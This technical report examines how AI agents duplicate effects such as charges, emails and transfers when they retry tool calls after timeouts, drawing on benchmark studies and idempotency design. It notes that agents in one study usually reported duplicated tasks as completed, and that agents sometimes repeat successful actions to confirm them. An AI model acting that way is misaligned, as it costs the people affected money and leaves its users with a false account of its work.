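# Duplicate effects when AI agents retry or re-run actions to confirm them

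## Why a timeout does not say whether an action happened

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that send email, charge cards, open tickets or write to databases. Many of these calls leave a lasting change in an outside system, which this report calls an effect. A duplicate effect is one that occurs more often than anyone intended, and it still counts as a duplicate if someone later undoes it. Agents can cause duplicates by repeating an action when they cannot tell whether the first attempt worked.

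Suppose an agent that handles subscription renewals asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200. The service charges the card and records the charge in its ledger, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent. Thirty seconds later, the agent's software stops waiting and reports a timeout. The customer has paid, but the timeout looks like a failure to the agent, and if it sends the charge again, the customer will pay $2,400 in total.

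Here the action took effect, but the reply never reached the caller. This is called a lost acknowledgement. Other sequences of events would have produced the same timeout, and another would have produced no error.

| What happened at the service | What the agent sees | What a second, identical charge request does |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived, or the service never executed it | Timeout | Charges the customer once, as intended |
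| The service charged the card and the reply disappeared | Timeout | Charges the customer twice |
| The service is still working, and the charge lands later (a late commit) | Timeout | Charges the customer twice, once the original lands |
| The service charged the card but crashed before extending the subscription | Timeout | Charges the customer twice, and may extend the subscription this time |
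| The network delivered the request twice and the service executed both copies (redelivery) | Success | Adds a third charge, though the agent has no reason to send it |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) builds all of these states into LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services for testing agents. LIMBO returns a byte-identical timeout whether or not the service executed the request. Li calls two hidden states s and s′ observation-equivalent for a response o when P(o | s) = P(o | s′) and every read made before the effect becomes visible gives the same result in both. By Bayes' rule, such a response doesn't change the relative odds of the two states. If lost requests and lost replies were equally likely before the timeout, they are equally likely after it. A real service that is overloaded probably times out more often on requests it is still processing, so its timeout is some evidence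 for a late commit, but far from proof.

Late commits also make it unreliable to check whether the action happened. A read-back, meaning a read-only query for the effect of an earlier action, finds no charge whether the service never executed the request or is still processing it. In one of LIMBO's fault modes, the delayed action takes effect between 40 seconds and two hours after the request, with a median of about nine minutes. Under Li's distribution of these delays, a check after one minute would come too early in roughly 92% of cases. Li chose the delays for a simulation, so this figure does not estimate how often real payment services behave this way.

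Like a timeout, a generic server error (HTTP status 500) can occur whether or not the action took effect, and LIMBO includes both cases. An unclear failure is any timeout or error after which the caller does not know whether the action took effect. By contrast, a refusal can be clear. When a LIMBO service rejects a call because the agent has sent too many, it has done nothing, so the agent can wait and try again.

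### Who knows what

"The agent" in the renewal example is several components. The model decides that a charge is due and writes a tool call. The harness, the program around the model, runs that call, keeps the model's context and may retry on its own. Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI are two harnesses in Li's tests. The tool turns the call into a network request. The service, here the payment company's system, commits the charge.

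A model instructed to renew one subscription must decide what to do without direct access to the service's ledger. Its only information about the ledger is what the service returns, the tool passes on and the harness puts in its context. If the harness retries after a timeout without reporting the retry, the model may receive only a success message when the customer has already paid twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe this as a split between a response channel, which carries what the agent sees, and an effect channel, through which the action changes the world. They call a tool atomic only if its response faithfully reports how the action changed the world. Agent designs often assume that tools are atomic. A lost reply breaks that assumption, and they point out that a naive agent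 treats the missing response as if the action had no effect. A batch operation that applies half its changes and returns a success code also breaks it, so even a success message can mislead.

### Requests that can bear repeating

Whether the mistake does any harm depends on the request. The standard terms come from RFC 9110, the specification of HTTP, which most web services use. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), as the document is titled, calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. Fetching the customer's list of charges with a GET request is safe. The server may still write a line to its access log, but the client did not ask for that and is not responsible for it.

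A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. A PUT request that sets the subscription's end date to 31 December is idempotent because sending it again leaves the same date, but it is not safe, because it changes the record. The server may reply differently to the second request. It may also log each request separately, because the definition concerns only the state that the client asked for.

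Creating a $1,200 charge with a POST request is neither safe nor idempotent, since each request ordinarily creates a new charge. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard (Jena and Dalal, 2024), classifies POST and PATCH, the method for partial updates, as non-idempotent.

Under Fielding's retry rule, a client may automatically repeat an idempotent request if the connection fails before it can read the response. It should not do so with a non-idempotent method unless it knows that this particular request is idempotent, or can detect that the server never applied the original. The renewal agent knows neither of these things after its timeout. Fielding notes that some clients guess anyway, for instance by resending a POST when the connection closes before any part of a response arrives, and calls this riskier.

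### Why more messages do not settle it

The agent and the service cannot reach full agreement by exchanging more messages, even if the service confirms the charge, the agent confirms the confirmation, and so on. The Two Generals' Problem, a thought experiment that the database researcher Jim Gray named in 1978, shows why.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by sending messengers across the valley, where the enemy may capture them. The first general proposes attacking at nine o'clock but will not move without an answer. The second agrees, then realises that the answer may not have arrived, in which case the first will not attack. The first general could send a third message confirming that the answer arrived, but would not know whether that message had arrived.

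To prove this, suppose that some fixed plan of messages works, meaning that both generals attack if every message arrives and neither ever attacks alone. Take a working plan with the fewest messages and look at its last message. The sender hears nothing afterwards, so the sender attacks whether or not the message arrives. The receiver must then attack even if the message does not arrive, or the sender would attack alone. The generals can therefore drop this message and still have a working plan, which contradicts the choice of a plan with the fewest messages. The shortest plan cannot have zero messages either, because the generals start without an agreed time.

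Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain that the generals lack the common knowledge a joint attack requires. Both must know the plan, both must know that both know it, and so on without end. No finite number of messages can produce common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. According to their theorem, as restated in *Common knowledge revisited*, any correct protocol guarantees that neither general ever attacks. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives a related theorem of theirs, that even the delivery of a single message can never become common knowledge over such a link.

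The impossibility of guaranteeing simultaneous action does not rule out charging a card exactly once. The agent and the payment service do not have to act at the same moment, and the service does not need to know that the agent knows about the charge. The renewal is handled correctly if the service charges once and the agent eventually finds out. Halpern and Moses show that weaker states of knowledge, which correspond to actions coordinated eventually or within a bounded time, are attainable in many cases of interest. In lecture notes for a systems course at the University of Texas, Dahlin similarly sets aside the unsolvable paradox and turns to a related practical problem that a request and an acknowledgement can solve.

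### Delivered once, or done once

A related problem arises with at-least-once delivery, one of three guarantees that a messaging system may offer. Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats a message until it receives an acknowledgement, so the message gets through but may arrive several times. Under at-most-once delivery, the message never arrives twice but may not arrive at all. Exactly-once delivery would rule out both loss and repetition.

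Lampson's *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* (1993) explains that preventing both lost and repeated messages requires the receiver to change some stable state, meaning state that survives a crash, every time it receives a message. Without that record, the receiver cannot tell after a restart whether it has already delivered an incoming message. A designer who leaves out that write has to accept either repeats or losses, and Lampson thinks losses are usually preferable, since few messages have idempotent effects. He also models a timeout as a crash. The protocol gives up and reports failure, although the message possibly "in fact has been or will be delivered". This description covers both lost acknowledgements and late commits.

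Engineers still disagree about whether exactly-once guarantees are possible. Some say exactly-once delivery is impossible because a sender that hears nothing back must either resend, and risk the message arriving twice, or stop, and risk it never arriving. But developers of systems such as Apache Kafka, which is widely used to store and pass on streams of messages, advertise exactly-once semantics.

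Both are right, because the impossibility concerns how many times a message arrives over an unreliable link, while Kafka's claim concerns effects inside Kafka. Kafka's servers recognise and discard repeated writes from a sender, and a program that reads messages from Kafka and writes results back can commit the results together with a record of how far it has read. After a crash the program may process the same message again, but readers that accept only committed results see its output once. Lampson had already described a simpler design of this kind, in which the sender tags each message with an identifier and keeps sending it. The receiver stores the unused identifiers durably and accepts each one only once, however many times the message arrives. Lampson notes that systems under names like "queuing system" use this protocol widely.

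The guarantee covers only the system that holds the records. Suppose a program reads "renew this subscription" from Kafka and charges a card at an outside payment company. The charge and the note that the program has handled the message are stored in two different systems, and no single write covers both. If the program charges the card first and crashes before making the note, it charges again after the restart. If it makes the note first and crashes before charging, it never charges the card. Agents work almost entirely across boundaries like this one, so an "exactly-once" label on one component is little evidence of what happened to the $1,200. The customer needs an exactly-once effect, meaning that the intended change happens once, however many times the request is sent.

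### A repeat looks new to the network

A more reliable network would not provide that guarantee either. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A partial version in the lower layers may improve performance, but the applications still have to complete the function.

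"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses duplicate suppression as one of its examples. A network can filter out copies that it made itself, but an application may resend a request to recover from a failure, and the network handles that request as a different message. For instance, a remote user who is puzzled by a lack of response may start a second login to a time-sharing computer, and no layer below the application can recognise that login as a repeat.

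When a model retries a charge after a timeout, the second charge goes out as a new request. TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic, discards packets that arrive twice on one connection, but it delivers this second request as normal. The harness may not detect the repeat either, since it receives another valid tool call with the same customer and amount. The payment service can't safely reject every charge that resembles an earlier one, because a customer may really want to renew two subscriptions at $1,200 each. Only the side that decided to make the charge knows whether the second request is a repeat or a new purchase, so it has to tell the service, for instance by sending an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat.

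Saltzer and colleagues make a related point about acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified senders when it had delivered a message to the target computer. This was never very helpful to applications, because much could go wrong between delivery and the target acting on the message. Only the target application can confirm whether it acted. For the renewal, a receipt from the network or from a queue in front of the payment service would show that the request had arrived, but not whether the service had charged the card.

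## Where repeated actions come from and how often they duplicate an effect

A customer can pay twice for one renewal even if the model decided to charge only once. The second charge may come from the network, a code library, the harness or a restart of the whole task.

At the lowest level, redelivery can repeat a request with no sign to the model or the harness, because the agent receives only a success message.

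A tool usually talks to a service through a client library, often called an SDK (software development kit). The library may automatically resend a request after a timeout or a server error, and the tool receives only the final outcome. Li treats up to three retries, with increasingly long pauses between them, as a common default.

The harness may also run a failed tool again, which repeats every step, including the ones that worked. If a renewal tool charges the card and then times out while emailing the receipt, a second run charges the card again.

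The model itself may call a tool again after an error appears in its context. Because it writes each call from scratch, the second email may have a slightly different subject line, or the second charge a different description, so a filter for identical requests can miss the repeat. Identical repeats can also cause harm. In one LIMBO run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini received a server error for an email that had been sent, and its next action was to send it again.

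Actions also repeat when an agent restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state that many harnesses return to after a crash. The agent then has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint, but the effects on outside services remain. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that recognises repeated transfers by their reference numbers. The checkpoint was placed just before a transfer. In all 10 trials with a restore, the model made up a new reference number and the bank paid again. In 10 trials without a restore, the bank never paid twice. An agent restored to that point can be expected to make the transfer, so the test is weak evidence of how often restores cause duplicates in practice. It does show that a bank's duplicate check can fail when the model writes a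 new reference number. An agent could lose the same information without a crash if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the record of the payment.

Finally, an agent may repeat a successful action to confirm that it works. After a database migration, it might run the script again to see whether any errors appear, or it might place a second order to make sure a checkout page accepts orders. Nothing has failed in these cases, so a limit on retries would not prevent the repeat. Agents duplicated nothing in LIMBO's fault-free episodes, but this is only weakly reassuring because its tasks do not require agents to prove that anything works, and most of its services let agents look up what they have done.

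### How retries multiply

Retries at different layers multiply. Suppose the model calls a charge tool up to three times, the harness runs a failing tool up to three times per call, and the client library makes up to three attempts per run. One intended charge can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If the limits count retries rather than attempts, each layer can make four attempts, and the total can reach 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Redelivery can add more copies.

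The agent usually sends far fewer requests than that maximum. If each request appears to fail with probability p, independently of the others, and every layer stops at the first success, the expected number of requests is (1 − p²⁷)/(1 − p). That is about 1.1 requests when p is 10% and about 9.4 when p is 90%. Real failures are not independent, since a struggling service tends to fail many requests in a row, and it may be executing some of the requests that time out. The layers therefore send the most copies when an error is the least reliable evidence that a request was not executed. The person who sets the harness to three attempts may also not know that the client library beneath it already makes three.

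LangGraph, a framework for building agents, illustrates how much the details of a default matter. It arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes. According to NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.2.0a3*, a copy of the release notes for a test version, LangGraph's developers made node timeouts "retryable by default". On its own, that line suggests that existing LangGraph agents began to repeat every step that timed out.

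LangGraph's developers were deciding how a new feature, node timeouts, would behave, and probably did not alter an old default. LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, the documentation from the company behind LangGraph, says that node timeouts require version 1.2, and NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph 1.1.10* lists them as added and then reverted before that earlier version. LangGraph repeats a timed-out node only if the node also has a retry policy. A policy allows three attempts, including the first, unless the developer chooses another number.

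If a developer sets both a timeout and a retry policy on a node that charges cards, LangGraph will probably send some charges again. LangChain kept the node-timeout error separate from Python's built-in timeout error so that the default policy would retry it. Before a new attempt, LangGraph clears what the timed-out attempt wrote to the graph's own state, but it cannot withdraw a request that has already reached a payment company. The default policy also repeats nodes after server errors with HTTP codes of 500 and above. LangChain calls this policy "intentionally conservative", which is fair for a step that only asks a language model for text, but when a charge returns a server error, it is often unclear whether the payment went through.

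### How LIMBO measures duplicates

Li's LIMBO study (September 2026) is the most detailed measurement of how often agents duplicate effects after such failures. Its six simulated services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Twelve task templates combine these services into ordinary office work, such as billing several customers for an invoice and telling the finance team, or refunding a duplicate charge while keeping the original. The longest task needs about ten writes. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

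LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault at the service boundary, meaning the point where a request reaches the simulated service. Eight can leave an agent wrong about what happened:

- four kinds of timeout, in which the service never executed the request, executed it and lost the reply, executed it 90 seconds later, or executed it after a random delay of up to two hours
- a generic server error (HTTP 500) with or without a hidden effect
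- a timeout on a batch of which the service had executed half
- a redelivered request

The other four faults are clear refusals, such as a rate limit or a renamed field. Li attaches each fault to a particular call, so every model gets the same fault at the same point in the same task.

A program grades each episode by comparing the service's ledger with the effects the task required. An episode counts as an exactly-once success if every required effect is present at the end, none occurred more often than it should have, and the agent damaged no unrelated records.

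The study covers 25,930 episodes. The main experiment used 7,484 of them to test nine models in a minimal harness, a simple loop that passes tool calls and results back and forth. Another 9,548 compared ways of handling failures, and 3,968 compared the minimal harness with three production ones. The remaining episodes tested waiting, instructions and other variations. Li fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Li later added several experiments, including the test of the "exactly once" sentence, and labels them exploratory. The paper is a preprint, and Li promises to release the code and data on publication.

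### Rates by fault and by model

Li counts six of the nine models as frontier models, the most capable group. After a lost acknowledgement, these six duplicated the effect in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked for it before retrying. After an HTTP 500 error that hid a completed action, they duplicated it in 8% of episodes. The two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated it in 18% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement and 47% after the misleading error. An "internal server error" probably looks more like a definite failure than a timeout does.

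Late commits and redelivery were much harder for the frontier models, which duplicated effects in 56% and 74% of those episodes. The table gives each model's duplicate rate in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. Its first column of figures combines lost acknowledgements, misleading 500 errors and half-finished batches, all of which an agent can resolve by looking up what happened.

| Model | Faults that a look-up can settle | Late commits | Redelivery |
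|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 (0–9) | 25 (13–42) | 74 (57–86) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 (0–9) | 46 (30–63) | 74 (57–86) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 (0–10) | 65 (48–79) | 74 (57–86) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 (0–9) | 68 (51–82) | 74 (57–86) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 (6–29) | 59 (42–75) | 74 (57–86) |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 (4–24) | 72 (55–85) | 75 (58–87) |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 (28–59) | 70 (52–83) | 75 (58–87) |
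| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 (11–37) | 71 (54–84) | 75 (58–87) |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 (68–92) | 84 (66–93) | 85 (68–94) |

The older GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes because of a usage limit, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures. The intervals are wide because episodes built from the same task template tend to turn out alike, and there are only twelve templates. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 on late commits is probably real, but many smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

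An agent can check for an effect before retrying and still duplicate it. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement, and published it again. The original request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault in the same task and also found no post, but it asked the simulated human operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once.

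The model makes no such decision under redelivery, so eight of the nine models have nearly identical rates. The 74% mainly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes do harm when the service executes them twice. The rate would be far lower under the same fault at a company whose services mostly accept idempotency keys and whose agents send them.

All these rates apply only once a fault has occurred. If one write in 1,000 ran into a late commit, a duplicate rate of 56% would mean about six duplicates in 10,000 writes. To estimate its own risk, a team also needs to know how often its services fail in each way, which LIMBO can't measure because its services are simulated.

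The control episodes support the view that uncertainty causes most of these duplicates. When a request ended in a timeout or a 500 error and the service had never executed it, agents duplicated effects in 0.6% of episodes and completed the task in 99%. After clear refusals, the duplicate rate was 0.4%.

Li also checked whether agents could tell a lost request from a lost reply. In pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the service had executed the timed-out request, the agent's first action after the timeout was the same 87% of the time. Two runs of the same episode matched about as often, in 82% of cases, so the agents evidently did not know whether the request had been executed.

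A better model helps with only some faults. When the agent can look up what happened, Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the choice of model. For late commits and redelivery, the choice of model accounts for only 8%, and most of the explained variation comes from differences in what the tools guarantee.

In LIMBO, agents showed no sign of taking more care with irreversible actions than with reversible ones. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

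### Harnesses and automatic retries

The production harnesses in the study were GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Hermes Agent. GPT-5.6 Sol gives the cleanest comparison because it ran in all of them. Its duplicate rate on faults that can cause duplicates was 35% in the minimal harness, 37% in Copilot CLI, 35% in Hermes and 36% in Codex CLI. Li had predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variation, but it accounted for almost none.

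The result supports the limited conclusion that wrapping a model in one of these three harnesses does not by itself change how the model responds to an unclear failure on a fairly short task. It does not show that all harnesses are equally safe. Li gave all three the same introductory instructions, restricted them to LIMBO's tools where they allowed it, and started every episode with a clean state, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal duplicates that come from restored checkpoints or from a summary that omits a payment.

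Automatic retries, by contrast, made the results much worse. In another experiment, Li put a layer that behaved like a typical SDK between four models and their tools. It repeated a call up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit, without telling the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate rose from 27% to 50%.

The retry layer also removed most of the advantage of using a stronger model. Without it, GPT-6 Sol acted exactly once in 79% of episodes and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in 59%. With it, the rates fell to 51% and 48%. GPT-6 Sol would usually have checked after a lost acknowledgement, but the layer had already resent the request before the model received a reply. The tasks still succeeded in nearly every episode, so a team that tracked only task completion would not have noticed the change.

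With a more selective layer, which retried only rate limits and temporary "service unavailable" errors (HTTP 503), the four models' exactly-once rates stayed within a percentage point of their rates with no retry layer. In LIMBO, both errors mean that the service did nothing, but a real 503 may come from a proxy with no record of what the service behind it did. With that caveat, the comparison is a good reason to switch off automatic retries of timeouts and other server errors for tools that charge, send or create things, and to retry automatically only after clear refusals.

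### What the "exactly once" sentence does

LIMBO's instructions include a sentence telling the agent to bill each customer only once. Few people would think to add this when asking an assistant to bill three customers, so LIMBO's main results might make agents look more careful than they usually are. Li tested this by removing the sentence for six models and comparing each episode with its original version.

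Without the sentence, the duplicate rate on faults that a look-up can settle rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The rate rose from 58% to 71% for late commits and from 74% to 75% for redelivery.

Longer guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, helped mainly the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li kept the original task sentence and added rules explaining, among other things, that a timeout doesn't mean an action failed. The duplicate rate of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash fell from 40% to 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 23% and GPT-6 Sol went from 20% to 22%. A generic request to think about why a tool call had failed did not help, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash had a duplicate rate of 42% with it.

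An explicit instruction is therefore easy to add and worth including, especially with a small or fast model. It does not address the faults that cause most of the frontier models' duplicates.

### Two higher figures from other studies

Two other studies from 2026 report figures of around 50%, but these measure different things from the 0.5% figure for frontier models after a lost acknowledgement.

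Shengyao Sun's preprint *Did it happen?*, as Li describes it, uses 81 templates for software engineering tasks and five models. Sun builds matched pairs of cases in which the agent receives an identical timeout, but the action took effect in only one. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a way to query the action's status or a stable idempotency key.

A blind retry does harm only when the first attempt took effect without the agent seeing it, because the retry then duplicates the effect. If nothing happened, the task requires a retry. LIMBO gives its agents read-only queries for nearly every service and an operator to ask, and frontier models generally use them. Sun's result is for models with neither a status query nor a stable key. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that what a model does after a timeout depends heavily on whether its tools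 let it find out what happened. Sun leaves out delayed visibility and partly completed actions, which are among the harder cases in LIMBO.

The other figure comes from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 workflows in eight areas of business software, including payments, databases and messaging. The main experiment used 12 of these workflows and two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. It ran each trial twice with the same random seed, once without a fault and once with a lost acknowledgement, to separate agents that could not do the task from those that could but failed to recover. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents succeeded in 83.54% of the fault-free runs and 39.03% of the runs with a fault.

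In a third of the pairs, the program around the model handled errors by "naive retry", resending a failed call up to three times whatever the error was. This produced duplicate effects in 512 of 960 trials (53.33%). The program made these retries without any decision by the model, and it would have repeated a more cautious model's calls in the same way. The figure therefore measures a retry policy rather than how often models decide to retry.

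The average also combines workflows with very different duplicate rates. Five of the twelve had nothing on the server to block a repeat, and in those workflows retries caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. In a database migration, a uniqueness rule rejected the second attempt, so there were no duplicates. The subscription renewal and wire transfer workflows had duplicates in 60% and 35% of trials, respectively. With a different selection of workflows, the same retry policy could have had an average duplicate rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

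Li's SDK-style layer had a similar duplicate rate, 50%, but the similarity is largely a coincidence. Li's 50% is an average over eight kinds of fault, including some in which the service had done nothing, while Sah and colleagues used only lost acknowledgements.

In both studies, the choice of framework made little difference. Sah and colleagues ran half their trials through LangGraph and half through a simple loop that called tools directly. Among the trials in which the agent had succeeded without a fault, it recovered from the lost acknowledgement in 46.47% with LangGraph and 46.97% with the loop.

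### Reports from the field

Evidence from real deployments is much weaker than evidence from these experiments. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and counted at least 45 reported problems with the side effects of tool calls. These included resent emails in CrewAI, tools that ran again after a user approved them in Claude Code, and repeated charges in n8n, a workflow automation tool.

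Most of these are reports by users on issue trackers and forums, and nobody has checked them against the records of the bank or mail server involved. The survey documents no financial loss confirmed by an affected company. Some entries are not about duplicate effects. The entry for Cursor, a code editor, is about an undo function that reverted the work of unrelated agents, and the discussion cited for LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, is about duplicate requests to the language model and the cost of the extra tokens. The source for n8n's repeated charges is a forum post that describes a way to prevent them.

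A few entries have firmer support. According to Zheng and colleagues, a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that the framework can repeat a step when it resumes interrupted work, and said that the design makes this hard to fix. The developers of the agent OpenClaw published a security advisory saying that replayed messages could make it process the same input twice. These reports show that the software can repeat work, but not that a customer paid twice as a result.

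Even a complete list of complaints would not show how often agents duplicate an effect, because it would leave out the runs that went well. Complaints probably also miss many duplicates. In LIMBO, agents that caused a duplicate usually reported the task as completed, which gives users little reason to check the ledger.

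## Sorting actions by what a second execution does

A repeated request does harm only if the second execution changes something. A team can check each action for this before letting an agent use it.

A team should classify each operation on each service separately, because one tool can cover operations that behave differently. In Li's LIMBO sandbox, the tool for publishing posts accepts an idempotency key on Mastodon but on no other network. A tool that runs any SQL statement or shell command can do almost anything, so it belongs in the least safe class unless the team restricts it to named operations.

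For each operation, the team can ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Does the operation only read? It is read-only.
2. Does a second execution with the same arguments leave the same state and send nothing to anyone? It is naturally idempotent.
3. Does the service reject a second execution because of a condition in the request or a uniqueness constraint in its database? It is guarded.
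4. Does the service accept an idempotency key for it? It accepts a key.
5. Can a read-back find the effect afterwards? It is non-idempotent but readable, and the team should note how long effects take to appear.
6. If every answer is no, or nobody knows, the team should treat it as non-idempotent and unreadable.

Documentation often doesn't answer these questions. The team can then call the operation twice in a test account and count the resulting charges, rows and messages. One extra charge proves that the operation is unsafe to repeat. Finding no duplicates is weaker evidence that it is safe, because some services discard repeats for only a few minutes.

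| Class | What a second execution does | Examples | Can anyone undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changes nothing | List a customer's orders | There is nothing to undo |
| Naturally idempotent | Leaves the same state | Set an order's status to "shipped" | Yes, by restoring the old status |
| | | Refund a whole charge, where the service refunds each charge only once | Partly, by charging the customer again |
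| Guarded by a condition or uniqueness constraint | Fails, and the first effect stands | Apply a migration whose name the database records | Depends on the migration |
| Accepts a key | Adds nothing, if both requests carry the same key | Place an order with a supplier that accepts keys | Partly, by cancelling it |
| Non-idempotent but readable afterwards | Creates a second effect, but a query can find the first | Start a deployment | Usually, by rolling back |
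| | | Send an email through a service with a searchable Sent folder | No |
| Non-idempotent and unreadable | Creates a second effect, and no query can find the first | Send an email through a service that keeps no record | No |
| | | Raise all balances by 10% without saving the old ones | Only from a backup |

The same action can fall into different classes at different companies. LIMBO's billing service treats a refund as naturally idempotent, but a service that allows partial refunds might pay back $50 twice on a $1,200 charge, because the two refunds add up to less than the charge.

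The last column lists reversibility separately because an action's class does not determine it. UndoBench (Sah et al.) sorts effects into reversible, compensatable (a new action can offset them) and irreversible. Deployments and emails can both be non-idempotent but readable, yet a team can roll back a second deployment but not recall a second email. When a team can't move an operation to a safer class, it can use reversibility to judge how much harm a mistake would do and so where to require a person's approval.

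### Duplicate rates by class

LIMBO's results suggest that the duplication rate depends heavily on the class of action. Li compared classes after four faults in which the service executed all or part of the request: lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors, late commits and half-finished batches. The six frontier models duplicated idempotent writes in 0.0% of these episodes and writes that accept a key in 1.5%. For non-idempotent writes, the rate was 28% when the agent had a strongly consistent read-back, which shows every completed write immediately, and 31% when the read-back lagged. Writes that agents could not read back had a lower rate, 13%, mainly because agents asked the human operator about them.

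The 0.0% is true almost by definition, since executing an idempotent write a second time adds no effect for the grader to count. The 1.5% is more informative, because a key works only if the agent sends it, and the frontier models sent one in 98% of these episodes without being told to.

The rates for strong and lagging read-backs are close partly because neither can detect a commit that happens after the check. The difference is much larger after a lost acknowledgement. When the agent looked for the effect before resending the request, it caused a duplicate in 0.8% of episodes with a strongly consistent read-back and 13.4% with a lagging one.

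The classes contain different tasks and services, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the class. In Li's main regression, which adjusts for the model and the fault, the odds of duplication are 6.4 times as high for non-idempotent writes with a lagging or missing read-back as for other writes. A second method, which accounts more cautiously for the small number of task templates, gives a ratio of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.0. It is fairly certain that the odds are higher for these writes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

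### Moving an action to a safer class

Only two of LIMBO's eleven non-idempotent write paths accept a key, and Li suspects many real services are worse. A team that controls the service or its database can often redesign the operation instead.

A warehouse has 100 items in stock and receives ten more. If an agent's tool adds 10 to the stock count, running it twice leaves the count at 120. If the agent instead reads the count and then sets it to 110, repeating the set request still leaves 110. The set request is idempotent, but it can overwrite other people's changes. If a customer buys three items after the agent reads the count but before it sets the new one, the count should be 107, but the agent sets it to 110.

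A version check prevents this. In HTTP, a server can send each record with an ETag, a label that changes when the record changes. The agent includes the label in an If-Match header when it updates the record, and the server makes the change only if the record still has that label. Here the sale has changed the label, so the server rejects the update with status 412 ("Precondition Failed"). The agent then reads the new stock of 97 and sets it to 107.

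A 412 can mislead the agent when the acknowledgement of its first request was lost. That request already set the stock to 110 and changed the label, so the retry also gets a 412. An agent that responds to every 412 by reading the stock and adding 10 will now write 120, adding the 10 twice, which the check was supposed to prevent.

Giving the delivery its own identifier solves both problems. The agent inserts a row recording that delivery D-4471 added ten items, the database allows each delivery number only once, and the stock is the sum of all such rows. A sale in the meantime adds another row, and a second attempt to record D-4471 fails.

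An agent can create an order in the same way. With POST, the server usually generates a new order number for every request. If the client instead chooses the number, such as ORD-7731, and uses PUT to send the order to an address ending in that number, the order already exists when a second request arrives. This works only if the retry uses the same number, and an agent restored from a checkpoint may generate a new one, as in Zheng and colleagues' bank test.

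If the client can't supply an identifier, a uniqueness constraint on business data can block duplicates instead. For example, allowing only one renewal charge per subscription and billing period blocks a repeat but still accepts renewals of two different subscriptions at the same price. The protection lasts only as long as the first row exists. If someone cancels an order by deleting its row, a late retry can create the order again.

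Like Kafka's guarantee, these constraints cover only the system that enforces them, so they can't stop a second email from an outside mail service.

### A migration that runs twice

Data migrations are a common case in which a team controls the database and can add the guard itself. Suppose an agent has to raise every account balance by 10% and runs this statement:

```sql
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance * 1.10;
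```

A script that adds 10% to a balance turns 100 into 110 on the first run and 121 on the second. An agent might run it again because the connection dropped after the first update took effect, or to confirm that the script works. The database reports no error either time, and nobody can tell from the 121 alone that the balance should be 110.

The guarded version first records the migration's name in a table that allows each name only once:

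```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO applied_migrations (name)
VALUES ('raise-balances-2026-10');
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance * 1.10;
COMMIT;
```

On the first run, the database commits the name and the new balances together, and a balance of 100 becomes 110. On the second, the INSERT violates the uniqueness constraint, the script stops and rolls back, and the balance stays at 110. If the second run starts before the first finishes, a database such as PostgreSQL makes the second INSERT wait until the first run commits or rolls back. Migration tools such as Flyway keep a similar table of applied versions.

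The script has to stop at the first error. After a failed statement, PostgreSQL rejects the rest of the transaction. SQLite and MySQL normally cancel only the failed INSERT, so a script that continued would run the UPDATE and leave the balance at 121 despite the guard.

If a table is too large to update in one transaction, the team can add a column that marks the accounts whose balances it has already raised, and update each balance and its mark in the same transaction. After an interruption, a second run changes only the accounts without a mark.

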